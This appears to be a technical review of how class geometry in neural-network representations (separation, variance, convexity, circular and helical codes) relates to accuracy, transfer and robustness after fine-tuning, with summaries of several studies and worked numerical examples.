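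$$\text{error rate} \le \sum_c p_c \sum_{k\ne c} \frac{v_c}{v_c+m_{ck}^2}$$

For two classes with $m = 0.6$ and $v = 0.04$, the error rate is at most 10 per cent. Halving the variance lowers this limit to 5.3 per cent. With ten classes and the original values, adding the 10 per cent limits for the nine wrong labels gives a limit of 90 per cent, which is too high to be useful. The bound is loose partly because $v_c$ includes spread in every direction, although only spread towards a boundary causes errors. A classifier can therefore be accurate even when variance is high, although low variance and well-placed centroids are enough to ensure accuracy.

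Sakamoto and Sato use the result to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then improves abruptly. They show that, with some strengths of weight decay, the classes can contract long after the network has fitted the training set, and that performance on new examples improves when they do. Ordinary fine-tuning may not contract the classes that much. In the runs by Hill and colleagues, within-class variability stayed well above zero.

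A second theorem in the same paper suggests what contraction might cost. Add a little random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the rescaled representation. The information that it still contains about the input, beyond the label, is at most

$$\frac{\bar v}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\bar v$ is the average within-class variance. Sakamoto and Sato call this information superfluous, which is true for the labels used in training. For someone who later wants to recognize film genres from the same representations, it is the information they need.

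### Accuracy from centroid geometry

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, predict how accurate a model will be on each class. They studied 36 pretrained models of images, sound and text without fine-tuning them. Their classifier scales every class centroid to length 1, takes its dot product with the example, and chooses the class with the highest result. By their definitions, an example of class $k$ beats a rival class $\mu$ when

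$$1-g + R\,(\sigma_k s_k - \sigma_\mu s_\mu) > 0$$

Here $g$ is the cosine between the two centroids, and $R$ is the typical distance of a point from its own centroid, divided by the centroid's length. The numbers $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_\mu$ are the fractions of that distance along each centroid's direction. The two $s$ values vary from example to example, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose $g = 0.5$, $R = 2$ and both fractions are 0.2. If the $s$ values are independent and normally distributed, the left side averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.57, so about 81 per cent of examples score higher for the correct class than for the rival. If the same spread instead lies in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, each fraction falls to about 1/64 and the standard deviation falls to 0.04. Errors then practically disappear, even though the classes are as wide as before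 and their centroids haven't moved.

Avidan and colleagues randomly rotated each class around its centroid in the stored representations of DINOv3, a vision model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet categories rose from 85.5 to 100 per cent. The errors had come from the part of the spread that points towards other centroids. Total spread predicts accuracy poorly by comparison. Among 89 classes with almost the same $R$, between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8 to 99.6 per cent. The Fisher score, which divides by total spread, would not reflect this difference in direction.

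The full theory combines a class's 20 strongest rivals. Its predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the classes' actual accuracies, both for DINOv3 and for the language model Qwen3-32B. The theory needed one fitted number for each model, because real spreads contain more extreme values than a normal distribution. Its inputs come from labelled representations of the same data on which the researchers measured accuracy, so its predictions are forecasts only in a limited sense. The theory identifies which features of an arrangement matter for classification, but it can't predict how fine-tuning will change them.

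Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more accurate even though their classes were wider. From 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 41 to 57 per cent and average $R$ rose from 1.98 to 2.20. The classes' directions also became more separate, with the cosine between a class and its strongest rival falling from 0.58 to 0.50. The fraction of spread along the rival's direction fell from 0.24 to 0.18.

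### Convex classes before fine-tuning

The shape of a class in the pretrained model might also affect how well the model learns it later. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A class split into two patches with another class between them isn't convex, even if each patch is tight.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in two ways, using the model's own labels. For the Euclidean score, they placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between two representations of a class, passed them through the remaining layers, and counted how many received the same label. For the graph score, they linked every representation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of a class, and counted how many points on the path belonged to that class.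 They applied both scores to models of images, speech, text, body movement and blood cells.

Fine-tuning generally made classes more convex. Classes that were more convex beforehand also tended to have higher recall afterwards, meaning that the fine-tuned model correctly labelled a larger share of their examples. Tětková and colleagues call this association strong, but the correlations are 0.22 for the graph convexity score and 0.24 for the Euclidean one, so convexity accounts for only 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in recall. Some classes, such as photographs of a distinctive object, may be easy to recognise, which would make them both convex before fine-tuning and accurately labelled after it. The convexity scores also depend on the number of classes and examples, which differed between the five domains.

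### Feature distortion and shifted data

The best-known evidence against moving pretrained representations concerns distribution shift. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new classification head. These are average accuracies over ten image datasets with a shifted counterpart:

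| Method | Same kind of data (%) | Shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning gained about two points on familiar data and lost about seven on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to the head and the features changing at the same time. Training changes the features of the training inputs to compensate for the new head's initial errors, but leaves features that those inputs don't use unchanged. The head ends up fitted to the changed features, so it is wrong for shifted inputs that rely on the unchanged ones.

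A network with a single feature shows how this works. The feature is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, the output is the feature times a head weight $v$, and the correct output is always $2(x_1+x_2)$. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so only $v$ needs to change, from a starting value of 0.5 to 2. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0). Full fine-tuning with small steps raises both $v$ and $b_1$ until their product is 2, at $v = 1.29$ and $b_1 = 1.55$. The weight $b_2$ never changes, because $x_2$ is zero throughout training. For the shifted input (0, 1), the network now outputs 1.29 instead of 2. Linear probing would have set $v$ to 2, which gives the correct output for both inputs. Fine-tuning after that would change nothing, since no error remains.

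Ren and colleagues stopped training the head early and found that preventing all feature movement isn't always best. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extended the analysis to language models and found that the head's vectors grow longer during linear probing, which limits how far the features move during fine-tuning.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much features changed but did not vary the distance between classes. Their result is evidence that a large, uneven change starting from a random head harms generalisation. Such a change usually also widens the gaps between training classes, but the distortion in the example does not involve classes and would occur without any widening.

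### Representational collapse and transfer

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, use the term representational collapse for the loss of generally useful information during fine-tuning, which is different from neural collapse. To detect it, they fine-tuned a language model on one task, froze it, and measured how well new linear classifiers trained on its representations performed on other tasks. Their remedy adds random noise to the input vectors and penalizes the model if its output changes. Models trained this way did better on the other tasks than models with standard fine-tuning.

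The remedy acts on the output, so we can't tell from it which geometric change caused the loss. Zhou and Srikumar's cross-task test in BERT at least fits the account, because training on parts of speech narrowed the gaps between the representations of different preposition meanings and lowered accuracy in classifying those meanings.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured separation itself. They trained the same image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with nine losses and regularizers, and computed

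$$1-\frac{\text{mean cosine distance within classes}}{\text{mean cosine distance between all examples}}$$

Class separation is the fraction by which the average distance between images of the same class falls below the average distance between any two images, so distances of 0.2 and 0.5 give a separation of 0.6. Of the losses compared, ordinary cross-entropy separated the classes least. Many of the alternatives were more accurate on new ImageNet images, but their frozen features worked worse on other image datasets. Measured with CKA, the representations differed between losses only in the last few layers. The choice of loss hardly mattered when the whole network was fine-tuned on each new dataset.

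In that last result, extra separation made the final layer less useful to a new linear classifier, but the earlier layers still supplied what the network needed to learn the new task. The effect also depends on which task's classes are separated. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) found that networks transferred better if pretraining left some variation within the pretraining classes. After fine-tuning on a new task, however, networks whose representations had collapsed more on the new task's classes were more accurate on it.

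All of this evidence has the same weakness, which is that a new loss changes the whole course of training and so may affect separation and accuracy independently. Some recent experiments instead target the geometry directly during training.

### Latent Cluster Correction

Ho Thanh (2025), in *Improving Fine-Tuning with Latent Cluster Correction*, adds a penalty for points that lie in the wrong cluster. The program links each representation to its nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into communities with many internal links. It then matches each community to a label. Several communities may share a label, because Ho Thanh had seen that a network can divide one class into separate groups and argues that forcing them together could be harmful. If a point $z_i$ lies in a community with the wrong label, its target $\bar z_i$ is the mean of its nearest correctly placed neighbours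 from its own class. For $N$ such points in $d$ dimensions, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d\,N}\sum_i \|z_i-\bar z_i\|$$

Ho Thanh fine-tuned two pretrained image networks on CIFAR-100 with a penalty, using 12 combinations of settings for each, and compared the results with the same fine-tuning without the penalty. ResNet-18's accuracy improved in all 12 cases, from 78.51 per cent to between 78.86 and 79.53. AlexNet's accuracy was 71.49 per cent without the penalty. Adding the penalty improved it in only two cases, by at most 0.23 points, and in the others it fell by up to 0.58 points.

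The 12 gains for ResNet-18 are less convincing than they look because all are measured against one baseline score. If that score was slightly low by chance, every setting would appear to help. Ho Thanh gives no error bars, calls the results preliminary, and lists a third network, TinyNet, without reporting its accuracy.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of geometry, because the penalty was a small extra term in ordinary fine-tuning and the network still learned from the labels at its output. In half the settings, the penalty acted on the logits. At best, the results show that better-sorted clusters can slightly improve accuracy on new images of the same kind.

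### Parallel directions in a rule-switching game

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, trained the geometry of a model's representations without training the model to predict the text. They used a game with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", each with the correct answer "left" or "right". Occasionally, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A player who understands this structure can switch every answer after one mistake, while a player who learns the words separately has to make a mistake on each.

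The researchers grouped the model's representations by three variables with two values each: the current rule (context), the response and the size of the reward. This gives eight centroids, like the corners of a box. Four edges of the box connect the two contexts, one for each combination of the other variables. Their method, GeoStruct, lowers the cosine distance between these edges, so it rewards making them parallel, and it does the same for the other two variables. If $e_1,\dots,e_4$ are the four edges for one variable, the loss for that variable amounts to the average over pairs of

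$$1-\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Edge length doesn't affect this loss, so GeoStruct tests a regular arrangement of centroids and doesn't directly reward wider gaps.

On the first new word after a mistake, accuracy rose from 45 per cent in the original models to 63 per cent. The share of games that showed inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent. The second rise is larger partly because it depends on a threshold. A game counts only if its accuracy on those words is significantly above chance, which requires ten correct answers when there are 12 rule changes, so a moderate rise in average accuracy can move many games past the threshold. Ordinary next-token training on the game did better on both measures, reaching 77 and 76.1 per cent.

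The main controls were the untrained models and the depth at which the constraint applied. Constraining the lower layers raised accuracy by 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant, while constraining the middle layers raised it by 16.6 points and the higher layers by 20.6. This difference suggests that the benefit doesn't come simply from extra training on the game's text. A stronger control would make the edges parallel for shuffled groups of trials.

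GeoStruct also had some access to the answers, because grouping trials by response requires a response label for each trial. The model may therefore have learned something about correct answers even without an output loss. The result covers only new rounds of the same game, and Zeng and Wang did not test whether the models became better or worse at anything else.

### Months arranged on circles

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest of these experiments in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?". Earlier work had found that the model answers these by ordinary addition (June is 6, and 6 + 4 = 10) and represents the numbers on circles. On a circle of period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a position because they have the same last digit.

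In the real model these circles are untidy. Todd and colleagues trained a small LoRA addition in layer 4 to tidy them up in layer 18, using circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and for the number of months to add. For each value $v$, let $\hat\mu_v$ be the current centroid, $\mu_v$ the ideal position and $r_0$ the original spread of the centroids. Let $\sigma$ and $\sigma_0$ be the within-class spread now and before training. On each circle, the loss is

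$$L = \text{average over } v \text{ of } \frac{\|\hat\mu_v-\mu_v\|^2}{r_0^2} \;+\; \lambda\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}-\tau\Big)^2$$

The first term moves the centroids, and the second keeps the classes from collapsing. In the best run, the target circles were 45 per cent larger than the originals and $\tau$ was 1.25, so each class was meant to spread out by 25 per cent. If both targets were met, the ratio of centroid distance to spread would rise by only 16 per cent.

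All training questions had sums up to 24, and the test went up to 96. The table compares this LoRA with one of the same size in the same layer that learned from the correct answers:

| Training | Sums 2–24 (%) | Sums 25–48 (%) | Sums 49–96 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Correct answers | 100.0 | 68.2 | 30.7 |
| Geometry only | 96.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

The model trained on geometry never received a loss on its answers, and its targets described the two numbers in the question but not their sum. It still did far better than the answer-trained model on the largest sums, which are a form of shifted data. But this comparison favours geometry. The best answer-trained LoRA, in layer 3 and with a higher rank, scored 71.9 per cent overall, compared with 73.3 for geometry. When the researchers chose both methods' settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both scored 62.8 per cent.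 The circles also came from classifiers trained on additions with numbers up to 199, which gave the geometry method some information about large numbers that the answer-trained model didn't get.

The control experiments changed what the geometry loss aimed for:

| Target | Accuracy on all sums (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.3 |
| Ideal circles | 73.3 |
| The model's own centroids, moved outward | 61.9 |
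| Circles in randomly chosen planes | 28.4 |
| Ideal circles with the numbers shuffled | 10.2 |

Of these experiments, moving the model's own centroids outward comes closest to testing wider separation alone, because it increases the distances between them but keeps their arrangement. Accuracy rose by more than 25 points. Spreading points on circles in random planes made the model worse, so separation helped only in directions that the model already used for the task.

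Contraction removed most of the benefit. In another version, the loss pulled every question onto the ideal position for its number, with no term to preserve the spread. Overall accuracy was 45.0 per cent, compared with 36.3 for the untrained model, but accuracy on sums within the training range was 65.4 per cent, compared with 79.0 for the untrained model. Adding the spread term to this version raised overall accuracy to as much as 69.6 per cent. Sakamoto and Sato's theorem describes the last layer with a fixed classifier, so these results don't contradict it. Layer 18 is followed by 13 more layers, which may depend on the variation within a class or fail on unusually regular inputs.

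### Better geometry and better answers

Todd and colleagues also tested whether the tidier circles themselves improved the answers. When they copied the trained model's positions on the circles into the original model, changing nothing else, accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training with the geometry loss had evidently changed the weights in a useful way, but much of the benefit came through directions that the loss did not measure.

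The second task gave a similar result. The model had to break lines of text at a constant width, which requires counting characters. In layer 5 it represents the count along a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. An ideal helix explained 69 per cent of the variance in the original model's representations, 73 per cent after training on line breaks, and 93 per cent after training on the helix alone. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 4.6 with line-break training and to 7.3 with helix training, so the model with the most regular geometry was not the most accurate. Copying the improved helix into the original model again reduced the error only slightly, to 12.9 characters.

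If an intervention on geometry improves behaviour, that does not prove that the measured geometry is the cause. A geometric target is one way to choose LoRA weights in an early layer, but those weights affect everything computed after them.

### Which kind of generalisation each result concerns

| Study | Kind of generalisation | Finding | Was the output also trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avidan and colleagues | New examples | Centroid directions and the direction of spread predict accuracy | No training |
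| Tětková and colleagues | New examples | Convex classes have slightly higher recall later | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | New examples and shifted data | Full fine-tuning gains on the first and loses on the second | Yes |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Transfer | Standard fine-tuning loses useful information | Yes |
| Kornblith, Chen and colleagues | New examples and transfer | More separation goes with gains on the first and losses on the second | Yes |
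| Ho Thanh | New examples | Small gains in one network, almost none in another | Yes |
| Zeng and Wang | New rounds of one game | More parallel directions improve inference | No |
| Todd and colleagues | New examples and shifted data | Geometric training helps, but copying the geometry doesn't | No |

Sorting the results this way resolves most of the apparent conflicts. A network with well-separated ImageNet classes can be better at recognizing new ImageNet photographs but a worse starting point for telling apart types of aircraft, because the aircraft task depends on differences within ImageNet classes.

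The results on shifted data are harder to reconcile, since full fine-tuning hurt in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, while geometric training helped with large sums in those by Todd and colleagues. The experiments differed in both the training and the kind of shift. Kumar and colleagues attached a randomly initialised head, let all the weights change, and tested on images from a different source or in a different style. Todd and colleagues strengthened a structure that the model already used, in directions chosen with knowledge of how it adds, and tested on larger numbers in the same sentence.

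None of these studies both varied separation in steps and tested the same model in all three ways. Researchers could do this by adapting the control that moved centroids outward. They could fine-tune a sentiment model with several target distances between its classes, keeping the target spread the same, and test each version on new film reviews, on appliance reviews and, with a new classifier, on film genres.
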